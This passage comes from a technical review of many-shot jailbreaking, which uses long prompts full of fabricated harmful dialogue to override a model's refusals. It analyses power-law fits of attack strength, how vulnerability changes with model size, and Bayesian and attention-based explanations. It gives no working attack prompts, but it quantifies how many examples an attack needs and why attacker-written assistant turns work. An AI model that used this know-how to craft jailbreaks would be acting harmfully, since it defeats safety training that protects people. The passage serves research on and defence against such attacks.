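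In their results, a lower NLL did not always mean a more successful attack. In one condition, the attack used made-up role tags instead of the real ones. After 48 examples of harmful questions and answers, the NLL per token was slightly below 1.0, yet the judges still rated 99% of the model's own answers appropriate. After 48 examples of insults, the same model had a higher NLL, which ought to mean a weaker attack, but the two judges rated 54% and 73% of its answers inappropriate. NLL can show whether an attack is getting stronger on one type of request, but it is a poor guide to which of two types is easier to jailbreak.

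### Other curves that fit

For the dangerous requests, even the shape of the curve is less certain than a straight line on a plot suggests. The plotted curves run from 1 to about 64 examples, and NLL stays between about 400 and 560. Many smooth curves look straight over such a narrow range. A power law that fell from 560 to 400 would have an exponent of about 0.08. A curve with the same endpoints that fell by a fixed amount with each doubling of the number of examples would never differ from that power law by more than about 1.5%.

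The floor is just as hard to determine. The same two endpoints fit an exponent of 0.08 with no floor, or an exponent of about 0.35 with a floor of 350. These curves differ by less than 5% in the middle, and Anil and colleagues published no error bars. Some floor is likely for long answers, because even a fully compliant model can word its reply in many ways, and no number of examples will make the exact wording predictable. Cagnetta and colleagues include a floor of this kind in their formula for ordinary text. A floor due to wording wouldn't protect anyone, though, since the model could comply every time while its NLL stayed in the hundreds. A floor would help a defender only if it came from a lasting tendency to refuse.

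The simple formula also fails at the other end. On the personality questions, the line becomes straight only after enough examples, and with few examples the curve is flatter. Anil and colleagues therefore propose an alternative, which they call a bounded power law:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

The new number, $n_c$, marks roughly where the examples begin to have a strong effect. When $n$ is much smaller than $n_c$, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost flat. When $n$ is much larger, the formula behaves like the ordinary power law. With no examples, it gives the finite value $C + K$, whereas the ordinary power law goes to infinity. The researchers put the psychopathy questions to an older family of models of several sizes, and the formula fitted the results well even for small $n$. They concede that it may fit better only because it has an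 extra number to adjust.

That suspicion has some support. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared the plain and bounded power laws with an S-shaped logistic curve and a curve they derived by treating the model as a Bayesian learner. They began with small models they had trained on artificial data. When fitted to all the results, the four formulas were practically tied, with average errors between 0.027 and 0.028. When each formula was fitted to only the first 5% of the points and used to predict the rest, the bounded power law did worst, with an error of 0.114, against 0.081 for the logistic curve, 0.062 for the plain power law and 0.049 for the Bayesian curve.

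Arora and colleagues also tried the formulas on seven Llama and Gemma models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Most of the differences between the formulas were too small to be statistically significant, so we can't tell from the results which formula is right. Formulas that agree over the measured range can also give quite different forecasts beyond it, which matters to a developer who wants to know what happens with ten times as many examples.

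### Extrapolating to a million tokens

A window of a million tokens holds about 3,700 examples of 270 tokens each. Anil and colleagues measured success on dangerous requests with up to 205 examples and plotted NLL with up to about 64. Extending the NLL line from 64 examples to 3,700 takes nearly six more doublings, about as many as it already covers. Claude 2.0 couldn't take a prompt that long, so any forecast for a million tokens has to be about another model and requires measuring that model's $C$, $\alpha$ and $K$ first.

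Such a forecast assumes that the exponent stays the same across those doublings. Ackerman and Panickssery raise the possibility that it doesn't, but note that the earlier study saw no change of slope as the number of examples rose into the hundreds on larger models. That result is only weak evidence about thousands of examples. The forecast also assumes that the NLL doesn't level off at a floor. A floor too small to notice at 64 examples could make up most of the remaining NLL at 3,700, because the part that falls as examples are added would have shrunk by then.

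It also assumes that the model makes as much use of its thousandth example as of its tenth, which a long context window doesn't guarantee. *Context Scaling* (2026), a survey of research on long prompts, distinguishes how much text a model can accept from how well it uses the evidence in that text. Arora and colleagues had to discard the last tenth of each window because many of their models performed worse near the end.

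Experiments with harmless tasks give mixed results at lengths well short of a million tokens. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy at sorting items into categories kept improving, but gains on other kinds of task shrank or varied. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of 12 Llama 2 models, the first few examples produced most of the improvement. *MatheMagic* (2025) used arithmetic with altered rules and up to 512 examples. GPT-5 stopped improving at around 32 examples, and the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell sharply after 128. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) found that some models that read images get steadily worse as examples are added, occasionally worse than guessing.

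These results don't refute the power law, because the studies measured accuracy. Accuracy can't improve further once the right answer is the model's most likely output, but NLL can keep falling as the model assigns that answer a higher probability. The results are still evidence against assuming that every model will keep benefiting from more examples.

Even if the slope is perfectly steady, predicting how many examples an attack needs requires knowing the NLL at which jailbreaks begin, and a small error in that threshold greatly changes the prediction. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated a threshold of around 1.0 per token for one set of harmful questions. From this they projected that a model they had trained to resist the attack would start to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, about four times what the model's context window holds. But the untrained model's NLL was already slightly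 below 1.0 in the condition where 99% of its answers were appropriate. If jailbreaks begin at that slightly lower level instead, then with the same slopes the trained model would start to fail somewhere between about 6,000 and 14,000 examples, or roughly 750,000 to 1.7 million tokens.

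## Whether larger models are easier to attack

Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family often learned the harmful pattern from fewer examples than smaller ones. Of their findings, this one most directly contradicts the hope that jailbreaks become less effective as models grow. The evidence for it is narrower than the evidence for the power law, and studies of other jailbreaks disagree about whether larger models are easier or harder to attack.

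### The comparison within the Claude 2.0 family

Anil and colleagues attacked five models from the same family, labelled "tiny" to "huge", and fitted a separate power law to each. The models had different numbers of parameters, and all had been trained with reinforcement learning. On many tasks, the larger models had higher exponents. The researchers concluded that the attack will probably work better on larger models unless developers find a fix that doesn't damage the models' other abilities.

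A small rise in the exponent saves the attacker a lot of examples. The invented yes-or-no question in the previous section had $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and it took 256 examples to bring its NLL down to 0.5. If a larger model has the same $C$ but an exponent of 0.6, it takes

$$n = \left(\frac{8}{0.5}\right)^{1/0.6} = 16^{1.67} \approx 102$$

However, a larger model may have a different $C$. If its safety training raised $C$ from 8 to about 14, it would again take 256 examples to reach the target. The larger model would then give the harmful answer less often than the smaller one with 16 examples (7% versus 14%), but more often with 4,096 (91% versus 88%). So a comparison at a single prompt length can't show which model learns the pattern faster.

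Anil and colleagues report that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of success, so a higher intercept didn't cancel the effect of the larger exponent over the range they tested. But they give no parameter counts, exponents or error bars, so readers can't calculate how much the exponent rises when a model doubles in size.

It is also unclear which questions the comparison used. The plotted NLLs lie roughly between 0.1 and 1, which fits one-word answers such as yes or no, whereas Claude 2.0's NLLs for dangerous requests reached the hundreds. The main text refers readers to an appendix for results on insults, but that part of the appendix covers the psychopathy questions and an older family of models. The published size comparison therefore doesn't show that larger models provide dangerous instructions after fewer examples.

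### A joint law for examples and parameters

The same appendix contains a formula in which model size has no effect on the exponent. Anil and colleagues fitted it to the older family, whose largest member had 52 billion parameters. It gives the NLL as a function of both the number of examples $n$ and the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{NLL}(n, N) = C_n\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

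The first term is the bounded power law from the previous section, with the same exponent $\alpha_n$ for every model. The second term replaces the floor $K$ and depends only on model size. Adding examples therefore lowers the NLL by the same amount in a small model as in a large one, and the large model's whole curve is lower. The formula fitted well on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

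This complicates the claim about exponents, because a lower floor can look like faster learning on a log-log plot. Suppose the examples contribute $8n^{-0.5}$ to the NLL in two models, and the floor is 4 in the small model and 1 in the large one. Between 1 and 64 examples, both NLLs fall by 7, from 12 to 5 in the small model and from 9 to 2 in the large one. But on a log-log plot, a straight line through the end points has a slope of $-0.21$ for the small model and $-0.36$ for the large one, so anyone who fitted power laws without a floor would conclude that the large model learned faster.

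The distinction matters less to an attacker than it might seem. In this example, the large model reaches an NLL of 5 after 4 examples and the small one after 64, even though the examples have the same effect on both. On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, larger models have lower floors because they have more knowledge and calculate better. But the floor for a harmful answer may not fall with size, because safety training can raise it.

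The joint law failed on the psychopathy questions, the only one of the three sets that tests for bad behaviour, so the reassuring result comes entirely from harmless tasks. The failure doesn't prove that the exponent rises with size on those questions, because a formula with six adjustable numbers can fail in several ways. A floor is less likely to explain differences on yes-or-no questions, where a model that has fully adopted the pattern can bring its NLL close to zero.

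The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the claim that better learners are more vulnerable. Larger models did learn at least one kind of bad pattern faster, but being larger doesn't always make a model learn faster.

### Examples that contradict training

Experiments with reversed labels, like those in Rao and colleagues' sentiment example, provide independent evidence because they also use examples to pull a model away from what it learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested such labels on several model families. When all the labels in the prompt were flipped, small models' accuracy fell only slightly because they kept giving sensible answers. Larger models' accuracy fell well below 50%, so they were following the examples against their prior knowledge. The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to the level of guessing.

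Later work on small models partly agrees. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models shown reversed sentiment labels gave the reversed answer 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is close to chance. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite. No answer to a two-way question can match both, so the rate would be zero for a model of any size.

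Training, as well as size, affects how readily a model follows examples with reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training in which arbitrary symbols replace the natural labels, so that a model has to rely on the examples in its prompt. At every model size, symbol-tuned models followed reversed labels much better than instruction-tuned models did. Instruction tuning, the usual training in carrying out users' requests, had weakened this ability.

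Sorting reviews is very different from answering a dangerous request, and none of these experiments involved a refusal. The closest comparison that uses harmful requests is in *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025), which also puts fabricated dialogue in the prompt. It found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models in most model families, with Llama 3 as an exception.

### Where the hope about size came from

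Before many-shot jailbreaking appeared, some experimental evidence supported the expectation that larger models would resist attack. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to get models to say harmful things in short conversations. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters. Each size had four versions: a plain model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that produced 16 answers and showed only the least harmful, and one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

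Only the last version became harder to attack as it grew. The other three showed a flat trend. So even the study most likely to have encouraged the hope that larger models would be harder to attack found that size helped only when combined with a particular kind of safety training.

The benefit also depended on how the researchers measured success. They saw the trend in harmlessness scores from a preference model, which provides the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the test partly measured how well the chat models had learned their training objective. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success, on a scale from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with model size. Those ratings were noisy, since reviewers who reread a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked.

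Ganguli and colleagues paired each chat model with a preference model of the same size, so the 52-billion-parameter chat model also learned from a larger preference model than the smaller ones did. A better preference model could have produced the improvement by itself.

### Later studies of other jailbreaks

Two years later, *HarmBench* compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families, using four attack methods, and found no correlation between size and robustness. Robustness differed substantially between families, and the paper attributed these differences to training data and procedures.

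Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) covered a much wider range of sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned ten Pythia models, the largest about 1,500 times the size of the smallest, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, without any safety training. They then attacked the classifiers by adding strings of tokens to the end of the input. Larger models were often somewhat more robust, but not consistently. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

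The pattern was clearer in Qwen2.5 chat models, which had been through safety training. The attack got larger models to answer harmful questions they had previously refused less often than it did smaller ones. Howe and colleagues think safety training explains the difference. The finding agrees with Ganguli and colleagues' main result, although the test covered only one model family and one generative task.

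In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a weak trend in the opposite direction. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks into a single measure of capability and compared it with how often each model resisted three kinds of jailbreak. The correlations between capability and resistance ranged from −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models tended to be easier to jailbreak. The correlations between training computation and resistance, based on the 21 models for which the researchers could estimate computation, were only −0.09 to −0.23. Ren and colleagues treat anything weaker than 0.40 as low. With so few models, the correlations with training computation could easily arise by chance. The attack prompts had also been developed against other models, so the results don't show how well each model would resist an attack designed for it.

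*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that more capable models are harder to attack. The researchers had language models attack 29 other models, in more than 600 pairings, using four methods in which the attacker writes or rewrites a persuasive request. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. From this, they forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them in capability.

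They cite Ren and colleagues as having found the same thing, but this looks like a misreading of a negative correlation. Ren and colleagues gave safer models higher robustness scores, so a negative correlation between robustness and capability means that more capable models were less robust.

Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't easily extend to many-shot jailbreaking. A more capable model has an advantage against an attacker who tries to persuade it. But a many-shot prompt doesn't depend on outwitting the model, and part of its effect comes from the model's ability to learn from examples. An improvement that helps a model recognize a false cover story could also help it learn the pattern in a many-shot prompt faster.

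Studies from 2025 and 2026 haven't settled whether larger models are generally easier to attack. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested twelve models with 400 harmful requests, sending the requests first on their own and then inside published jailbreak templates. The results for two model families are below, as percentages of requests answered.

| Model | Parameters | Plain request | With a jailbreak |
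|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4 | 17.4 |

The fall is steep, but the largest drop in each family coincides with a change in set-up. Pal ran the small models in compressed form on a single graphics processor and used an online service for the large ones. The Llama models also come from two generations. Outside these families, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini answered 25.4% of the jailbreak prompts and the 47-billion-parameter Mixtral 8x7B answered 41.0%.

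Pal's results also show a large difference in success rates, mainly because large models were less likely to answer the plain request. The templates multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 6 to 18 in all twelve models, with only weak evidence that they affected small models more. The large models' lower starting rate resembles a higher intercept in many-shot jailbreaking, though Pal's test had no equivalent of adding more examples.

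Other recent results show no consistent trend. *JailBound* (2026) found that the most vulnerable models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series were mid-sized, with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) concluded that size didn't predict robustness, but it compared only seven models, all between 3 and 14 billion parameters. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), size had almost no correlation with the average attack success rate (+0.11). For two attacks written in meaningful language, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, so larger models tended to be easier to jailbreak. The paper's explanation is that larger models understand such prompts better and follow them more faithfully.

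A small model can also appear robust because it doesn't register the attack. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted a harmful question into a model's reasoning while it worked on a harmless one. The smallest model in each family resisted best and was also the most likely to continue with the original question as if nothing had been inserted. This kind of robustness would disappear as the model improved.

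### Size, learning from examples and safety training

Commercial developers tend to increase the number of parameters, the model's skill at learning from examples, and the amount of safety training together. If better learning helps the attacker and more safety training helps the defender, more parameters have no single effect on jailbreaks. This could explain much of the disagreement between studies, since each compared a different mixture of the three.

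Safety training can matter much more than size. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, four early Llama models, including all three sizes of Llama 2, resisted attack far better than their capability scores predicted. The researchers suggest that Meta had trained Llama 2 to refuse very readily, sometimes even when a request was harmless, and had trained Llama 3 8B on attacks. Later Llama models lost this advantage and followed the same trend as other companies' models.

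It is less clear whether the same amount of safety training has more effect on a larger model. Arora and colleagues tested this with toy models of up to 114 million parameters. They trained the models on equal amounts of text from five artificial sources, then continued training on just one source, with the other four standing in for unwanted behaviour. With enough further training, a model's predictions at the start of a prompt abruptly shifted to the favoured source. Larger models needed more training to make this shift, which suggests that a developer who scales up a model has to scale up its safety training to get the same effect.

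Howe and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, although each round used more computation. In each round, the researchers attacked the classifier and added the attacks to its training data. Larger models were also more robust when the attack string appeared near the end of the input instead of at the very end, where it had been during training. No model size was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning.

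These results can both be true. Arora and colleagues' further training contained only good behaviour, while Howe and colleagues trained their models against the attack itself. A larger model may retain more of its original range of behaviour and still learn faster from direct training against an attack. Neither experiment is close to a commercial chatbot. Arora and colleagues used tiny models and artificial text, and Howe and colleagues used classifiers and attacks without example dialogues.

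Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation the attacker and defender need. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that it could eventually disappear if the trend continued. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker strengthens the attack mainly by lengthening the prompt, so these results can't be applied to it directly.

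The Claude 2.0 comparison varied size within one family, but Anil and colleagues don't report whether every model received the same amount of safety training, or whether it worked equally well on each. A better-controlled test would train models of several sizes until a harmful answer was equally unlikely from each after one example, then measure how quickly further examples changed that likelihood. It would also need to vary safety training and skill at learning from examples among models of the same size, as the symbol-tuning experiments did for skill. The higher exponents show that some larger models were more vulnerable to this attack, but not that their size was the cause.

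## Explanations of why examples override refusals

The measurements so far show that adding examples strengthens the attack, but not how. Researchers have proposed three accounts. In the simplest, part of the network averages a signal from the examples, and the average becomes less noisy as the number of examples grows. In a Bayesian account, the model infers from the examples what kind of speaker's text it is continuing. In a more recent account, the prompt acts like a brief period of harmful fine-tuning. Researchers have only partly tested the assumptions behind each account, and not all of the predicted curves resemble the published ones.

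### Averaging a signal across the examples

Most large language models today are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads. A head passes information from earlier tokens to the token the model is processing, dividing a fixed amount of attention among those earlier tokens. Anil and colleagues built a toy model around a single head, simplifying what other researchers had found in prompts with about ten examples.

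In the toy model, early layers gather information about each example at that example's last token. A head in a middle layer attends equally to all of these last tokens and passes the average to the final question. The remaining layers produce an answer using only the question and this average.

Let $v_i$ be the vector, or list of numbers, that the head would pass on if it attended only to example $i$. With $n$ examples, it passes on

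$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

If the attacker draws the examples at random from a large pool, $h_n$ has the same mean $v$ for every $n$, but its spread shrinks as $n$ grows. The covariance of $h_n$ is $\Sigma/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the individual $v_i$.

Now let $f$ be the probability of a harmful answer, and let $x$ be the final question's own contribution to what the later layers receive. A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point by its slope and curvature there. Around $x + v$, it gives

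$$f(x + h_n) \approx f(x+v) + \nabla f \cdot (h_n - v) + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_n - v)^{T} H (h_n - v)$$

where $\nabla f$ is the slope and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. The slope term averages to zero over many random prompts, because $h_n$ equals $v$ on average. The curvature term doesn't, because it depends on squared deviations, which average $\Sigma/n$. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x+h_n)] \approx f(x+v) + \frac{1}{2n}\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

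where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Anil and colleagues omit the factor of ½, which changes the size of the last term but not how it depends on $n$. The expected success probability therefore approaches its limit as $1/n$, a power law with an exponent of 1. If that limit is above zero, NLL approaches its own floor with the same exponent, because a small change in a probability produces a proportional change in its logarithm.

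An exponent of 1 doesn't match the published curves well. On the personality questions, NLL fell by several orders of magnitude while the number of examples grew about a hundredfold. An exponent of 1 allows a fall of only two orders of magnitude over that range, and a fall of three needs an exponent of about 1.5. For dangerous requests, the fall is too gradual for an exponent of 1. A curve with that exponent that falls from 560 with one example to 400 with 64 must have a floor of about 397, and it reaches 418 after only eight examples. A straight line on log-log axes between the same end points passes through 473 at eight examples. A bend that large would be easy to see in the plots, but they look roughly straight.

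The toy model also fits short prompts poorly. The mean of $h_n$ is the same for one example as for a thousand, so extra examples help only by reducing noise. Suppose the later layers convert a score into a probability along a logistic curve, the average example scores 2, and the scores of individual examples have a variance of 4. The success probability then approaches 88% as the number of examples grows, and the formula already gives 86.5% with ten. Claude 2.0, however, refused almost every dangerous request after eight examples.

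Anil and colleagues describe a second source of the same power law, which copes better with short prompts. A head always gives some attention to the special token that marks the start of the text. If that token attracts $w$ times as much attention as one example and contributes the vector $v_0$, then

$$h_n - v = (v_0 - v)\left(1 + \frac{n}{w}\right)^{-1}$$

Here the average signal does grow with the number of examples. If the start token attracts as much attention as 50 examples, eight examples receive 14% of the head's attention and 205 receive 80%. The bracketed term has the same form as the bounded power law, with $w$ in place of $n_c$ and the exponent fixed at 1.

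Arora and colleagues reject the toy model because it predicts a plain power law, whereas curves that also level off at small $n$ fit real models better. The start-token version does level off at small $n$, so this objection doesn't apply to it, but it still has the wrong exponent. Anil and colleagues left it to others to look for either mechanism in a real model.

### Inferring what kind of speaker is answering

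A language model learns to continue text from many kinds of speaker, from careful professionals to fictional villains. To predict the next word well, it has to infer from the text so far which kind is speaking. On the Bayesian account, safety training makes a helpful but law-abiding speaker far more likely at the start of a conversation, but each harmful example is evidence for a different speaker.

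*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives the general formula:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the kind of speaker, $P(\theta)$ is its prior probability, before any examples, and the product measures how well that kind of speaker accounts for the answers $y_i$ to the requests $x_i$. The paper states as a theorem that a language model implicitly computes this quantity. However, the proof only applies Bayes' theorem to a mixture of speakers that the paper has already assumed. It shows what an ideal learner would do, and only experiments can show whether language models do the same.

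With just two possible speakers, one who complies with everything and one who refuses harmful requests, the formula reduces to multiplication. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the compliant speaker by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier that speaker is to have produced the example. If the prior odds are one in a million and the ratio is 1.2, the odds become even when

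$$n = \frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{\ln 1.2} \approx 76$$

If safety training reduces the prior odds of a compliant speaker to one in a billion, the attacker needs about 114 examples. Making that speaker a thousand times less likely adds only 38 examples to the prompt. This would explain how a model can refuse almost every harmful request in ordinary use and still comply when given a prompt of moderate length.

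### A proof that long enough prompts exist

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used this idea to prove a general result, about a year before Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking. They write the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight $w$, and a well-behaved one:

$$P = w\,P_{\text{bad}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{good}}$$

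Every sentence gets a behaviour score from −1 to +1. The proof assumes that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative value $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. It also assumes that each sentence drawn from the bad component supplies, on average, more than $\beta$ units of evidence for it, where a unit is one natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. There is then a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

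sentences that pushes the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, for any small positive $\varepsilon$. However small $w$ is, as long as it isn't zero, a finite prompt is enough.

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so describing the model as a mixture assumes very little. The theorem depends much more on the assumption that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt. A model that can start out compliant and then refuse once a request becomes dangerous enough might have no such component. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the required prompt fits in a context window.

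Another theorem by Wolf and colleagues helps explain why fabricated dialogue is so useful to an attacker. In a real conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to supply extra bad text to outweigh them. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes the assistant's side too, so there are no refusals to outweigh. System prompts also help the defender, but in the same analysis the attacker can overcome one with a prompt that grows in proportion to the system prompt's length.

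They tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using "agreeableness" as the behaviour. Nobody can extract a model's bad component directly, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly, sampled text from it and fed that text to the original. They estimated from how quickly the two models' predictions converged that about three sentences would change the original's behaviour, and it did change at around that length. Adding a standard safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

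The estimate of $\beta$ was five times larger for the chat model than for the base model, which had received no safety training. Training a model to avoid a behaviour may therefore make the behaviour rarer, which lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, but also easier to recognise when it appears, which shortens it. If $\log(1/w)$ rose from 5 to 20 while $\beta$ rose from 1 to 5, the main part of the formula would fall from five sentences to four. Wolf and colleagues offer this account of training only as a conjecture, and their estimates depend on how closely the fine-tuned copy resembles a real component of the model.

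### A Bayesian formula for the whole curve

Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives the length of prompt at which a model gives way. Arora and colleagues derived a formula for its behaviour at every length. In a simplified version with two tasks, the probability of the next matching answer is

$$p(n) = \pi_n P_1 + (1-\pi_n)P_2, \qquad \frac{\pi_n}{1-\pi_n} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{P_1}{P_2}\right)^{kn}$$

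The prior $\rho$ is the initial weight on the task that the examples demonstrate, and $\pi_n$ is its weight after $n$ examples. $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities of a single example under the demonstrated task and its alternative. The efficiency $k$ lets one example count as more or less than one full Bayesian update. In the case with prior odds of one in a million, $(P_1/P_2)^k$ is 1.2. The derivation treats the examples as identical, so each one multiplies the odds by the same factor.

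This formula extrapolated best on artificial data, but its advantage depends on how Arora and colleagues limited the number of adjustable parameters. A different way of limiting them raised the error from 0.049 to 0.060, barely below the plain power law's 0.062. The unrestricted version fitted the complete curves about as well as any formula but extrapolated worst of all, with an error of 0.182.

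The artificial data also favoured the Bayesian formula, because a learner given an equal mixture of five sources should infer which one it is reading. The test is still informative, because the formula's parameters matched what they are meant to represent. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as the equal mixture implies, and efficiency rose when each example was longer and so contained more information.

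The advantage disappeared on the Llama and Gemma models, where all four formulas had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. Arora and colleagues say real models' behaviour is compatible with the Bayesian account, but don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. They also used their Bayesian formula to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after safety training, and found that the training had mainly lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour.

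An ideal Bayesian learner would also shift toward compliance much faster than Claude 2.0 did. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the probability of the compliant speaker rises from 10% to 90% over 24 examples. Claude 2.0 answered 14% of violent requests after 64 examples and only 39% after 205. Averaging could explain part of the difference. If each request has its own threshold, the average success rate climbs slowly even though the model switches abruptly on each one. But even on a single yes-or-no question, the ideal learner's curve has the wrong shape. Once the compliant speaker is more likely, NLL falls by a constant factor with each example, so a log-log plot curves downward more and more steeply instead of following a straight line.

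### Discounted evidence and steering

Bigelow and colleagues keep the Bayesian framework but assume that each new example adds less evidence than the one before. In their model, the total evidence from $N$ examples grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent of the power law for NLL. Both columns of the table below start from prior odds of one in a million and reach even odds at 76 examples. The right-hand column uses $\alpha = 0.5$, so evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples.

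| Examples | Compliant speaker, equal evidence per example | Compliant speaker, discounted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 57 | 3% | 14% |
| 76 | 51% | 50% |
| 95 | 97% | 84% |
| 152 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Discounting makes the transition more gradual. It also means that lowering the prior adds more to the number of examples an attacker needs. Lowering it from one in a million to one in a billion raises that number from 76 to 171, compared with 114 without discounting.

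The new idea in Bigelow and colleagues' study is to change the prior directly. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass along as it processes a prompt. The researchers made the vector for each personality by averaging the activations that go with answers matching the personality and subtracting the average for answers that don't. They predicted that steering would add a constant to the log-odds whatever the examples:

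$$\log \text{odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $b$ is the prior, and $a$ and $\gamma$ set how much steering and examples count. If $b = -8$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the model reaches even odds at 64 examples without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 36, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 100.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples and five personalities, three of them from the original many-shot experiments. Steering moved the S-curve left or right. For steering strengths left out when fitting the formula, predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted where the model would switch from one personality to the other, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama, 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B adopted the personalities after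 only a few examples, substantially faster than the smaller models, which agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding about model size.

These predictions are good and cover a combination of interventions that a curve fitted only to the number of examples couldn't. But they hold only within limits. Stronger steering made the answers drift back towards 50%, and steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. The main tests used yes-or-no questions, so they don't show whether the formula would work for a page of dangerous instructions.

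The formula also fails to reproduce the power law from which Bigelow and colleagues derived the discount. In the example with $b = -8$ and no steering, going from 100 to 400 examples raises the log-odds from 2 to 12, and NLL falls from 0.13 to about 0.000006. A power law with the same exponent would only halve the NLL. The two formulas can look alike across 128 examples, particularly when researchers compare probabilities, which are already close to 100% where the formulas disagree.

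A more direct test went against the Bayesian account. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model is given 50 coin flips and predicts the next one, either immediately or after generating ten more flips and adding them to the prompt. The generated flips contain no new information, so over many repetitions the average prediction should be the same either way. The paper tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The property held when the models generated a little data, but in some settings the predictions drifted when they generated more. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with additional data at the rate it would in a Bayesian learner.

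This rules out the strict account for those tasks, but perhaps not the looser idea. In ordinary documents, order matters, and recent text is usually a better guide to what comes next than earlier text. A learner that gives recent text more weight for this reason could be using evidence sensibly and still fail a test that assumes order doesn't matter, as with coin flips.

### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

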